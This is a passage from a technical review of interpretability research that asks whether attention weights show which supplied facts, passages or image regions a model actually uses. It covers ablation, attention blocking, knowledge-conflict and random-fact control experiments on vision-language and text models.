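These results concern image regions and words, not knowledge triples. Even the gradient method did worse in transformers than in simpler models, and Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common as they added layers.

The test's result can depend on how a researcher removes an item, as the jellyfish example shows. The tail has the largest weight. If the researcher removes it and rescales the other weights, the lead of Cnidaria rises from 1.18 to 1.89, and the weight fails the test. If the researcher replaces the tail's value with zeros, the lead falls to 1.10, and the weight passes. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an item, so their overall rates depend less on any one method, but the result for a single question could still depend on the method. The test also counts a tiny change in confidence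 the same as a large one, and it checks only the top item.

For a model with only three components, a researcher could compute attention times gradient for the head, relation and tail of every question, rather than just for the component with the highest weight. They could then check each sign against the effect of removing that component.

### Low attention on a fact the model needs

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that attention can be a poor guide to what determines a model's answer when the model has several ways to find a fact. The experiment tested language models with text-only prompts. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The pairs were random, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training and had to get it from the list.

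The main model Zeng and colleagues study, Qwen3.5-9B, combines two types of layer. Most layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a summary of fixed size. Every third linear layer is followed by an ordinary softmax attention layer, which can look up individual earlier tokens. They cut the model off after different layers and found that it first retrieved the right value at one softmax layer, which they call the reader. Normally, the reader puts 0.83 of its attention on the correct entry.

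They then set the output of the linear-attention block just before the reader to zero. The reader's attention on the correct entry fell to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers found the entry instead. The right value's lead over an alternative, the same kind of quantity as in the contribution formula, fell from 23.8 to 11.6. A plot of the reader's attention alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was not using a fact it needed.

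Accuracy alone would also have been misleading, because it didn't reflect the loss of half the lead. The backup wasn't always complete. Accuracy fell to 0.76 when the prompt listed each value before its key, and in the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 0.13.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final position from the first run into the second. The reader's attention moved to the entry that the first prompt had asked about, and so did the model's answer, in 99% of pairs. Copying the output of any other block never changed the answer. This is much stronger evidence than a plot, because the researchers changed something inside the model and predicted which answer it would give. The experiment shows that the block's output selects the entry, but it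 doesn't isolate the effect of the reader's attention weights, because the later softmax layers follow the same output.

Granite4.0-7B, a model from another family, shows why that distinction matters. It has two readers, each with its own block before it. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted only the first block, 0.80 of the first reader's attention moved to the other entry, but the answer changed in only 3% to 6% of pairs because the second reader still looked up the original entry. Transplanting both blocks changed the answer in 90% to 100% of pairs. The answer therefore stayed the same when attention collapsed in one model, and usually stayed the same when the first reader's attention moved to a different fact in Granite.

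### Cutting a single connection

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the answer position, the last token before the model replies, to a chosen part of the prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision–language model. They set the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax in all 36 layers, which makes those attention weights exactly zero. They tested 250 yes/no questions, each paired with an image, in two prompt orders. As a control, they blocked attention to an equally long stretch of random text.

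| Attention blocked from the answer position to | Image first, then question | Question first, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| The question (change) | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| The image (change) | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| Random text (change) | −0.008 | +0.004 |

When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. Guessing would get about half of the items right, so this drop removed a large part of the model's advantage over guessing. When the question came first, blocking it had no detectable effect, and the model depended on its direct view of the image instead.

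The model could still have used the image despite the image's zero in the first column. The question's tokens came after the image, so they could carry information from it to the answer position. Abhinandan and colleagues make the same point about the question, which remained in the prompt and available to every other token. Their method measures the effect of one direct connection, so it doesn't capture information that takes other routes.

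Attention weights gave some indication of which connection mattered. On a separate set of 150 items, when the question came last, the answer position's attention peaked at 0.148 on the question and 0.094 on the image. When the question came first, it peaked at 0.068 on the question and 0.237 on the image. In each order, the part with the higher peak was the one whose removal hurt. But the size of a weight was a poor guide to the size of its effect, since the 0.094 peak on the image went with no effect and the 0.148 peak on the question went with a clear one.

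A knowledge triple in a prompt can influence the answer through the same indirect routes. When the facts come before the question, as in *MMCOMET*'s prompt, the question's tokens can attend to "Cnidaria" and carry that information to the answer position. Blocking attention from the answer position to the triple might then leave the answer unchanged even if the model had copied the triple's tail. To close those routes, a researcher would have to block attention to the triple from every later token or remove the triple from the prompt.

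## Where attention does pick out the right fact

Attention weights sometimes identify the right fact, in some cases about as well as a search engine. The best evidence comes from systems that choose among many complete facts, whereas GEL-VQA only divides its attention weight among the parts of a single triple.

### Ranking triples by attention

Wang and colleagues tested this in KBLaM, their text-only version of Llama 3 8B. They asked it questions about triples in a knowledge base and ranked the triples by their average weight across all 32 attention heads in the 15th layer. They counted how often the right triple came first (top-1 accuracy) and how often it was in the top five (top-5 accuracy). Training had rewarded only correct answers, so any ability to rank the right triple highly was a by-product.

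On synthetic triples that weren't in its training data, KBLaM usually ranked the right one first, even in large knowledge bases. It was less accurate on triples from the emails of the energy company Enron, which look quite different from the training data. Wang and colleagues plot these accuracies without giving the numbers, but they also compare them with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a question. On the synthetic triples, KBLaM's top-5 accuracy was about the same as BM25's and its top-1 accuracy was slightly worse, while on the Enron triples BM25 did better. KBLaM did better when the question and the triple used different names for the same thing, such as "Euler's Building" and "Euler's Edifice", so its attention weights reflect more than shared words.

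In *AtlasKV*, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) retrained KBLaM on Llama 3.1 8B and reported its accuracy on Enron. They also reported the accuracy of their own version, which differs mainly in its training data.

| Triples in the knowledge base | KBLaM, top-1 (%) | KBLaM, top-5 (%) | Their version, top-1 (%) | Their version, top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
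| 100 | 50.9 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 92.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 47.3 | 56.4 | 80.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 27.3 | 47.3 |

With 10,000 triples, 7.3% is far better than the 0.01% expected from random guessing, but the triple with the most weight would still be the wrong one more than nine times out of ten. The retrained model may be weaker than the original, because Huang and colleagues used a much smaller sentence encoder. The test was also small. From 100 triples upwards, every percentage in the table fits a test of 55 questions, which would make each question worth almost two points. Even so, the gap between the two versions is large. KBLaM's training triples had only three relations (description, objectives and purpose), while the other version's had far more varied relations. How well attention finds a fact therefore depends on the training data as well as the design.

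A good ranking makes the weights plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not necessarily faithful. The ranking is more informative on KBLaM's synthetic data, because a correct answer has to come from the supplied triple. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and then write values that had little to do with them. For example, "Maserati Vasco da Gama" is a smart lighting system, and "Posh Poodle" is a line of organic teas. Llama 3 couldn't have learned these facts in training or guessed them from the names, and it couldn't give sensible answers without the triples.

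The separation isn't perfect. One synthetic triple gives "The Mamas and the Papas" the objective of promoting good parenting, which a model might guess. But the separation is still much cleaner than in the Enron data, where one triple describes the law firm Allen & Overy as a solicitors' partnership, which Llama 3 may well know already.

Wang and colleagues report ranking and answer quality separately, so their averages can't show whether the weights explain KBLaM's mistakes as well as its successes. Matching weights to answers for each question would have made the synthetic results even stronger. For example, if KBLaM described Posh Poodle as a smart lighting system and the Maserati triple had the most weight on that question, the weights would explain the mistake.

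The other layers ranked the triples much less accurately than the 15th. In the early layers, the vectors for different triples were almost the same, so attending to one rather than another would have made little difference. When Wang and colleagues supplied the triples only at every tenth layer, the model stopped refusing questions that the knowledge base couldn't answer. They suspect that triples in the early layers act as a soft prompt, a set of vectors that steers a model much as a written instruction would. If so, the model needs triples in those layers regardless of which facts they contain, and early attention to a triple isn't evidence that the model is looking up its content.

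### Training attention to choose the right fact

*SR-KI*, the other text-only system, trains the attention of a single layer to select the right facts. To find the layer where the facts matter most, it first supplies the correct facts to one layer at a time, gives random wrong facts to all the others, and checks the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answers were best when the 25th layer had the correct facts. This tests reliance because it changes the facts themselves.

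The same search in Llama 3 8B pointed to the 30th layer, although KBLaM, which uses the same language model, ranks triples well at the 15th. The two systems are only loosely comparable because their training data and sentence encoders differed. Still, the layer where attention is easiest to interpret may not be the one where the facts most affect the answer.

The developers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the chosen layer for giving the correct facts more weight than the highest-ranked wrong ones. To test this, they assigned each fact a random capital letter, stored the letter as a separate entry in the knowledge base, and asked the model to give both the fact and its letter. Because the letters were random, no model could have learned them in earlier training. The table compares this system with a version of KBLaM that the same team trained without the attention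 term.

| Entries in the knowledge base | Attention trained? | Correct letter (%) | Needed entries ranked at the top (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 97 | 22 |
| 100 | Yes | 98 | 98 |
| 1,000 | No | 78 | 5 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 95 | 94 |
| 10,000 | No | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 78 | 87 |
| 40,000 | Yes | 69 | 80 |

With 100 entries, the model without attention training gave the right letter 97% of the time, although attention in the 25th layer ranked only 22% of the needed entries at the top. The model must have used those entries, perhaps by looking them up in another layer. Training the attention raised the share ranked at the top to 98% but improved letter accuracy by only one percentage point. At this size, supervision mainly made attention better at identifying facts that the model was already using.

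When a knowledge base has more than 100 entries, SR-KI keeps only the 100 with the most attention, and the layers after the 25th receive only the entries that the 25th selected. When each later layer made its own selection instead, accuracy on the letters fell from 78% to 50% with 10,000 entries. The 25th layer's weights clearly affect the answer here, because they determine which entries the later layers receive. A fact outside the selected 100 can't reach the later layers' attention, so a very low weight is good evidence that those layers didn't retrieve it, but a high weight shows only that the fact was available to them.

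One variant of the system replaces each entry's attention score with the highest score in a window of seven entries before selecting 100. With 10,000 entries, this raised the share of correct letters from 78% to 87%, but the share of needed entries ranked at the top fell from 87% to 16%. Part of that fall may be due to ties, since neighbouring entries now often have the same score. But 96% of the needed entries were still among the selected 100, and that was evidently enough, even when the right fact didn't have the most weight.

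The developers also supplied random wrong facts to every layer before the 25th, and the answers were about as good as before, or better. The developers suggest that facts in those layers may only trigger the later layers, which fits the soft-prompt explanation for KBLaM.

Supervised attention can also improve answers in multimodal models. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen vision–language models to attend to the image regions that support an answer, applying this training signal only when the model's answer was correct. Average scores were 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with the same training without the attention signal. The gain shows that the signal was useful, but not that any particular answer depended on the marked region. The marked regions also gave the models information that the comparison models never received, which may have improved their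 image processing more generally.

### A second pass over the evidence

Morini and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for multimodal models that work with retrieved text. Their method, Look Twice, needs no training. A search supplies three Wikipedia articles, and the model generates the first token of its answer. Look Twice then scores each sentence in the articles by the attention its tokens received from the last input token, averaged over all heads in the second half of the layers. It highlights sentences that score more than half the top score and, for most models, deletes those that score less than a sixth of it.

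For the image, the program uses the attention from the words that name the object in question, such as "female butterfly", in the middle half of the layers. It ignores image positions that behave like attention sinks and crops the image to a box around the remaining attention. The model then answers from the cropped image and the edited text.

Ignoring the sinks made the boxes much more accurate. On a set of ordinary photographs, the share of boxes that matched the object reasonably well rose from 8% to 44%. (A match required the overlap to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes covered.)

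Across four sets of questions, average accuracy rose in all ten models that Morini and colleagues tested, by between 3.1 and 12.5 points. Qwen2-VL-7B improved the most, from 22.9% to 35.3%. But the method also shortens the input a great deal, and a shorter input might help whichever sentences remain. Morini and colleagues therefore compared attention with other ways of choosing about 30% of the text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the image left unchanged:

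| Text that the model received | Encyclopedic-VQA (%) | InfoSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the retrieved text | 30.2 | 24.5 |
| Random sentences | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| The first sentences | 25.8 | 28.4 |
| Sentences that BM25 ranked highest | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| Sentences that the model listed when asked | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Sentences with the most attention | 32.1 | 29.4 |

Attention did much better than random selection, so the weights do contain information about where the evidence is. But it beat BM25, which uses nothing from inside the model, by only 0.2 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 1.2 on InfoSeek. On InfoSeek, keeping only the first sentences gave 3.9 points of the 4.9-point gain. Part of attention's small lead may also come from highlighting the sentences it selected, since Morini and colleagues don't mention markers around the sentences the other methods chose.

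Morini and colleagues found that highlighting the selected sentences, without deleting anything, raised accuracy from 30.2% to 31.4% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 24.5% to 25.1% on InfoSeek. Highlighting all the text made no real difference. The image crops contributed little in this model. With the full text, they left accuracy on Encyclopedic-VQA at 30.2% and added 0.4 points on InfoSeek.

The choice of layers mattered far more. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on a separate set of questions was 32.6% when the program scored sentences with the last half of the layers, 28.4% with the middle half, and 21.3% with the first half. An attention plot from the early layers would have been a poor way to identify the evidence.

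Even with the best layers of the same model, only 62% of the sentences the program highlighted came from the right article. It highlighted about two sentences per question. The 62% figure doesn't measure how many of the highlighted sentences contained the answer.

In the most revealing experiment, Morini and colleagues gave the models only the correct Wikipedia article for each question, so the models didn't have to find it. Look Twice still raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.4% in the 3B model and from 65.0% to 70.4% in the 7B model. At least 5% of the questions therefore went from a wrong answer to a right one. The model's attention in the first pass had already picked out helpful evidence, but the model didn't use it well without the second pass.

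Attention can locate evidence well enough to improve a model's answers. But if a model can attend to the right sentence and still answer wrongly, an attention plot highlighting that sentence doesn't show that the answer came from it.

### Learning which heads to trust

Look Twice weights every attention head in the chosen layers equally, while the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for text-only models learns a separate coefficient for each head. One of their examples shows why this helps. Given a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answers 21 yards and adds that the three field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. One head in the 19th layer puts high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report. Two other heads, in the 6th and 25th layers, put high weights on words that seem unrelated, and the word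 with the highest average score across all heads seems arbitrary.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues predicted the effect of hiding part of the input by adding up the scores of everything still visible. They fitted the coefficients so that these sums correlated as closely as possible with the measured probabilities of the answer. Because correlation ignores scale, the scores can show that removing one fact would lower the answer's probability more than removing another, but not by how many percentage points.

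Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well on news summaries and question answering as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked on whole sentences. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model. Methods that remove parts of each new input need at least 32 runs for similar accuracy.

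Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose which passages to delete in HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two passages from a larger collection. Deleting the low-scoring passages improved the models' answers more than deleting passages by average attention did.

This is the best case for attention as an explanation, because the scores predict the effect of removing part of the input. But they have the same limits as removal, so a sentence that the model copied from can get a low score if the model could also have produced the answer from its training. Adding up separate scores is safer for complete triples than for the components of one triple, because each complete triple states a separate fact.

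Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MultAttnAttrib*, apply a related idea to four vision–language models that answer questions about long documents. They use selected attention heads and calibrated thresholds to find the source of an answer. Many of the heads that retrieve text also retrieve images, but the best heads for images are in deeper layers than the best heads for text. Morini and colleagues, by contrast, used the middle layers for images and later ones for text. These results don't contradict each other, because the two methods measure attention differently, but a choice of layers that works in one system may not work in another.

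Tran and colleagues rely on labels that mark where the evidence is, which favours heads that find the correct source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues rely on the measured effects of removal, which favours heads that find the source the model used. Wallat and colleagues call the first kind of citation correct and the second faithful.

### What the successful cases have in common

Four conditions recur in these cases, and GEL-VQA's published averages for head, relation and tail don't clearly meet any of them.

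| Condition | Where attention worked | GEL-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole facts compete for the weight | KBLaM and SR-KI rank complete triples, and Look Twice ranks sentences | The three components of one triple share the weight |
| The query depends on the question | The queries come from tokens of the question or from later tokens that can use it | As described, the queries come from the triple itself |
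| Researchers select layers or heads | One layer in KBLaM and SR-KI, half the layers in Look Twice, a coefficient for every head in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method | There is one attention layer, and the published numbers are apparently averages over its heads |
| Researchers check the weights against a known result | The correct triple, the accuracy of the answers or the measured effect of removal | Kim and colleagues report no such check |

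The last condition matters most for a claim about use, and the kind of check also matters. Comparing the weights with the correct triple shows whether attention picked out the right fact, but only changing the facts or the model's access to them can show whether the answer depended on that fact.

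## Third step: change the facts and see whether the answer changes

The earlier tests on attention weights mostly kept the facts the same and changed only how much weight each one got. Testing whether a model relies on the facts requires changing the facts themselves. Researchers have done this with several multimodal models, but the best-controlled experiments used text-only models.

### GEL-VQA with no triple, a predicted triple and the true triple

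Kim and colleagues trained one model without triples, one that uses the triple it predicts, and one that receives the true triple in both training and testing.

| Questions | No triple: accuracy (%) | Predicted triple: accuracy (%) | True triple: accuracy (%) | Whole triple predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual | 21.51 | 45.08 | 66.01 | 47.17 |
| English | 21.90 | 47.83 | 66.68 | 47.59 |
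| Korean | 21.16 | 50.30 | 72.25 | 50.43 |

These differences are very large, especially compared with the 0.04 points that the attention layer added on bilingual questions. Some of the effect is unsurprising, because the true triple often gives the model the answer's own vector. Even with the true triple, the model gets a third of the bilingual questions wrong, partly because of the ConvKB vectors. When vectors from another method, TransE, were used for the same facts, accuracy rose from 66.01% to 79.56%.

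The three columns come from separately trained models, so they don't show what one finished model would do if its triple changed. GEL-VQA is also trained on an extra task, predicting triples, with the same image and question networks it uses to answer. Learning to name jellyfish could improve its answers even if it never looked up a fact. Some of the 24-point bilingual gain from predicted triples may come from this extra training.

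In every row, the accuracy with predicted triples is close to the share of questions for which the model predicts the whole triple correctly. This suggests that GEL-VQA answers correctly when it predicts the right triple and fails when it doesn't. But two overall percentages can't show whether that is true of any single question. For the bilingual questions, 45.08% and 47.17% add up to less than 100%, so the questions with correct answers and those with correct triples might not overlap at all.

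The match may also be partly a coincidence. Suppose GEL-VQA answers 66.01% of questions correctly when it predicts the right triple, the same rate as when it is given the true one, and 21.51% otherwise. Its bilingual accuracy would then be 0.4717 × 66.01 + 0.5283 × 21.51, or 42.5%. That is also close to the real figure, even though about a third of the correct triples would have led to a wrong answer. The same calculation gives 43.2% for English and 46.9% for Korean, each a few points too low, perhaps because a partly correct triple also helps.

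Reporting accuracy separately for questions with right and wrong triples would be more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the answers depend on the triples. An easily recognised animal makes both the triple and the answer easier to predict, so both could be right even if the answer didn't depend on the triple. Testing for that dependence would require replacing the triple in the trained model while keeping the image and question the same.

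Kim and colleagues did change the questions, replacing nouns with broader terms. GEL-VQA's accuracy fell from 45.08% to 36.24%, while the accuracy of the model without triples fell only from 21.51% to 20.76%. They attribute GEL-VQA's drop to the model struggling to find the right triple. That is plausible, but a vaguer question is also harder to answer even with the right triple, and the model without triples had little accuracy to lose.

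### Removing triples from other multimodal models

DMMGR, the model that weighs five retrieved facts, has a module that uses the triples to guide its reasoning over the objects in the image. When Li and Moens removed the triples from this module, accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.9%, a difference of roughly 470 questions in a test set of about 31,400. That difference is too large to be due to chance in which questions were in the test, though accuracy could also vary between training runs.

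The experiment removed the triples from only part of the model. In the published equations, the last layer receives both the image module's result and a vector that combines the question with the retrieved facts. The 1.5 points therefore measure how much the facts help the model interpret the image, and the model's total reliance on them could be much larger.

Design changes that kept the same facts had bigger effects on accuracy. Storing the facts in a simpler memory, with one average vector per triple, gave 27.3%. Keeping the original memory but adding a third reasoning step gave 27.1%. A drop in accuracy after a design change is therefore weak evidence about the facts, unless the change affected only the facts.

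*MAGIC-VQA* (2025) varied the number of facts instead. It supplied Qwen2VL and GPT4o-mini with zero to ten commonsense triples, and accuracy was highest with six. The paper attributes the decline after six to irrelevant or redundant facts. If so, the extra triples changed some answers for the worse, so a model can be sensitive to facts that it should ignore. A version with the same number of random triples would have shown more about whether the content of the triples mattered.

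### Giving a model a false fact

The most direct way to test whether an answer follows a fact's content is to make the fact false. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, did this with 669 facts. They replaced the tail of a true triple with another of the same type, such as by changing Elon Musk's birth year to 1974. Each model first gave its original answer to the question without the conflict. It then received an image and a text containing the altered fact, and answered a multiple-choice question.

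| Model | Kept its original answer | Followed the altered fact | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Each question had four options, so a model that guessed would often have chosen one of the two that matched neither its original answer nor the altered fact. The models rarely did so (last column), which suggests they seldom followed the altered fact by luck. On nearly half the questions, the supplied text changed the answer.

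The other half are harder to interpret. A model that keeps its original answer may have ignored the text, or read it and rejected it as false. The same model might still rely on supplied facts when they are true, or when it has no other information about the subject. So although an answer that follows a false fact is good evidence that the model relies on supplied facts, an answer that doesn't is only weak evidence against it.

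The photograph can also contradict the text. When Jia and colleagues changed the name of the thing in the picture, such as by calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text 15% of the time and kept its answer 81% of the time. False heads and false tails in a triple test different things, because a false head can clash with the photograph in this way but a false tail may not. For example, a photograph of a jellyfish gives no clue that its phylum isn't Mollusca.

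Whether a model follows a fact also depends on how the fact arrives. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, asked 13 multimodal models questions without any evidence, five times each, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then supplied a passage contradicting that answer, either as text or as a picture of the text. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer three times out of three. They compared the two rates with

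$$G=\frac{\text{rate}_{\text{image}}-\text{rate}_{\text{text}}}{\text{rate}_{\text{image}}+\text{rate}_{\text{text}}}\times 100$$

On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the pictured passage 2.5 times as often as the typed one (*G* = 42.86). GPT-5.4 also followed the pictured passage more often (*G* = 15.29). On another dataset, an older and smaller LLaVA model followed typed passages about twice as often as pictured ones (*G* = −34.17).

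When the models received a text and a picture that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge, the order often determined which one the model favoured. InternVL3-8B nearly always favoured the text when the text came last (*G* = −93.03) and mostly favoured the picture when the picture came last (58.77). On the same dataset, reversing the order reversed the preference of 8 of the 13 models. These were ordinary knowledge questions rather than questions about photographs, but the results still suggest that conclusions from testing a model with typed facts may not apply to facts it receives as a scanned page.

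A conflict test works best on questions for which the model can produce both answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, with one question about the strawberry's colour in the picture and another about the usual colour of strawberries. It analyses only the examples where the model answers both correctly. A similar check for triples would ask the model for the jellyfish's phylum without the triple, then ask what phylum the altered triple gives. If the model can't extract "Mollusca" from the altered triple, it hasn't chosen its own knowledge over the triple.

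This test is needed even when a model is accurate with true facts. In *CounterCount* (2026), sixteen vision–language models counted the parts of familiar things with 91.6% accuracy when the pictures were normal, but only 49.5% when the number of parts was unusual. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number, so the models had often answered from memory. Likewise, a model given the correct triple may answer "Cnidaria" without using the triple.

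Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identifies attention heads that favour either what the model remembers or what the image shows. Of the 20 heads that most favoured the image in LLaVA-Next, 13 were the same in two separately built datasets; in Gemma3, 14 were. When the researchers strengthened the heads that favour memory, the models' answers relied more on memory, which is causal evidence about attention. But the study compared memory with images, and other heads might handle a supplied triple.

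### Changing every fact in the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, changed a whole knowledge graph at once. Their models answered text-only questions or recommended music and films. The question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, combine BERT with facts from ConceptNet and use attention to weigh paths through the graph. They trained each model on the original graph, froze the model, and then altered every edge in the graph.

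They altered the edges by swapping relations between them, replacing each relation with the least plausible one, or connecting the head to a different tail. In the deletion test, they removed all but ten edges. The table gives percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

| Graph in testing | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
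|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Tails changed | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by a learned program | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

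The two datasets give nearly opposite results. On OpenBookQA, replacing every relation left RN's accuracy at 66.80% and lowered MHGRN's by only 0.4 points. Even with ten edges left in the graph, both models did about as well as before and far better than BERT alone. Their advantage over BERT can hardly have come from facts they received during the test, but it may have come from training with an additional module. Replacing that module's output with zeros lowered accuracy to 64.80% for RN and 66.40% for MHGRN, a larger drop than deleting almost every edge caused, so the module seems to contribute something that doesn't depend on the facts.

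On CommonsenseQA, replacing the relations removed the graph's entire benefit, so these models did rely on the relations for at least some questions. A likely reason for the difference from OpenBookQA is that CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet, so the graph tends to contain the link that a question is about. Raman and colleagues emphasise how little the altered graphs hurt performance, but that summary fits OpenBookQA much better than CommonsenseQA.

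The learned program in the last row also replaces relations, choosing from the least plausible ones, but it earns a reward when the model's answers stay correct. On CommonsenseQA it preserved about half of the graph's benefit, even though most of the resulting facts made little sense. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as a person would. That is fair, but the models don't necessarily ignore the graph. RN scored 53.42% with implausible relations on random edges and 55.21% with carefully chosen implausible relations, so its answers depended on which relations the graph contained. The program may have found relations that are useful signals for the model regardless of what they mean to people.

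Three people also rated the paths that received the most attention from MHGRN on 60 questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 on both datasets for making sense. They scored only 0.081 on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA for relevance to the question and answer. Paths from the altered graph scored 0.115 and 0.100 for relevance, so raters found them no less relevant overall.

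These ratings measure plausibility, and they are noisy, since the raters agreed only slightly with one another. They also covered the top path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, for which a relevant path may not exist. Still, the ratings give little support for showing users the most attended path as the reason for an answer.

### Training with random facts

Raman and colleagues changed the facts after training. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used random facts in both training and testing. They used 12 datasets to examine five systems that add facts to text-only language models such as BERT. Most of the tasks involve identifying names, types or relations in a text. In some runs, they replaced the facts with random numbers (Gaussian noise).

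| System and task | No facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

All the scores are F1. Scores with matching and random facts differ only slightly, and scores with noise are almost as high. Someone who compared only the first two columns would conclude that the facts had improved the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that these systems treat facts much like noise, which can help training by adding variety to the data. The first column is less reliable than the others because its figures come from earlier papers, and the LUKE figure is for a different language model.

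The test can also detect facts that matter. Fu and colleagues tried simpler facts that give only an entity's name, type and general concept, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). On FewRel, where the task is to identify how two entities are related, F1 was 87.34 with matching facts and 83.43 with random ones, compared with 84.89 for BERT alone. With longer facts from Wikidata, the advantage of matching facts over random ones tended to shrink as the number of facts per entity grew.

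A model trained on random facts can learn to ignore them. If it scores well, the task doesn't require the right facts, but a model trained on matching facts may still have learned to depend on them. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing which facts the model had in training and which it had in testing.

| Facts in training | Facts in testing | What the comparison with real facts shows |
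|---|---|---|
| Real | Altered or mismatched | Whether the finished model's answers depend on the facts |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | How much of the improvement a model can get without the right facts |

Raman and colleagues ran the kind of test in the table's first row, and Fu and colleagues ran the kind in the second. Showing that a particular model used a fact requires the first kind, while showing that knowledge is the reason for an improvement requires the second.

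### Two controls for a knowledge mechanism

Experiments from September 2026 show how easily attention weights can mislead without controls. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) tested two of their own mechanisms for building a graph of concepts into a text-only language model. All three work at a start-up, SeKondBrain AI Labs. They used the 77-million-parameter model flan-t5-small and 200 test questions that require combining several passages. Every version of the model received the same passages.

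The first mechanism adds a number to the attention score of two words when the graph links their concepts:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+B\right)V$$

Here *B* contains the added numbers, and training determines how much the links count. Duggal and colleagues compared the model's attention to pairs of words whose concepts belonged to the relevant evidence with its attention to other pairs of words linked to concepts. The relevant pairs received 2.758 times as much attention on average, and the ratio was above 1 for all 197 questions where they could calculate it. On a chart, these ratios would look like strong evidence that the graph steers the model towards the right concepts.

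They then set *B* to zero and measured again, and the ratio was 2.759. The model already favoured the relevant concepts, partly because words for related concepts tend to be close together in a text. With the mechanism on, all 200 answers were the same as before.

The disabled-mechanism control repeats an attention measurement with the knowledge mechanism switched off, to check whether the same pattern appears anyway. This can happen because relevant facts tend to contain words that a language model would attend to in any case. An attention chart from the enabled model alone can't reveal this, however many questions it covers.

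Duggal and colleagues also found that the mechanism had no effect because the numbers it added were too small. These numbers averaged 0.002, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. Multiplying the added numbers by 1,000 changed 122 answers, but F1 (here the overlap in words with the correct answer) fell from 0.188 to 0.157. The attention ratio also fell, to 2.257, so attention did not become more selective.

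The second mechanism lets the model attend to separate vectors for the concepts. Its first version left the model almost unable to answer, with an F1 of 0.006. F1 was still only 0.003 with the concept signal forced to zero, so the concepts couldn't be the cause. The problem was a normalization step that rescaled the model's internal vectors. After a fix and three passes through the training data, F1 was 0.221 with the mechanism and 0.188 without it, a statistically significant gain.

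For the mismatched-knowledge control, Duggal and colleagues trained and tested the same mechanism with concepts from other questions. F1 was 0.213, so about three quarters of the gain came without the right concepts, presumably because the mechanism added trainable parameters to an otherwise frozen model. Without this control, that part of the gain could have been wrongly credited to knowledge.

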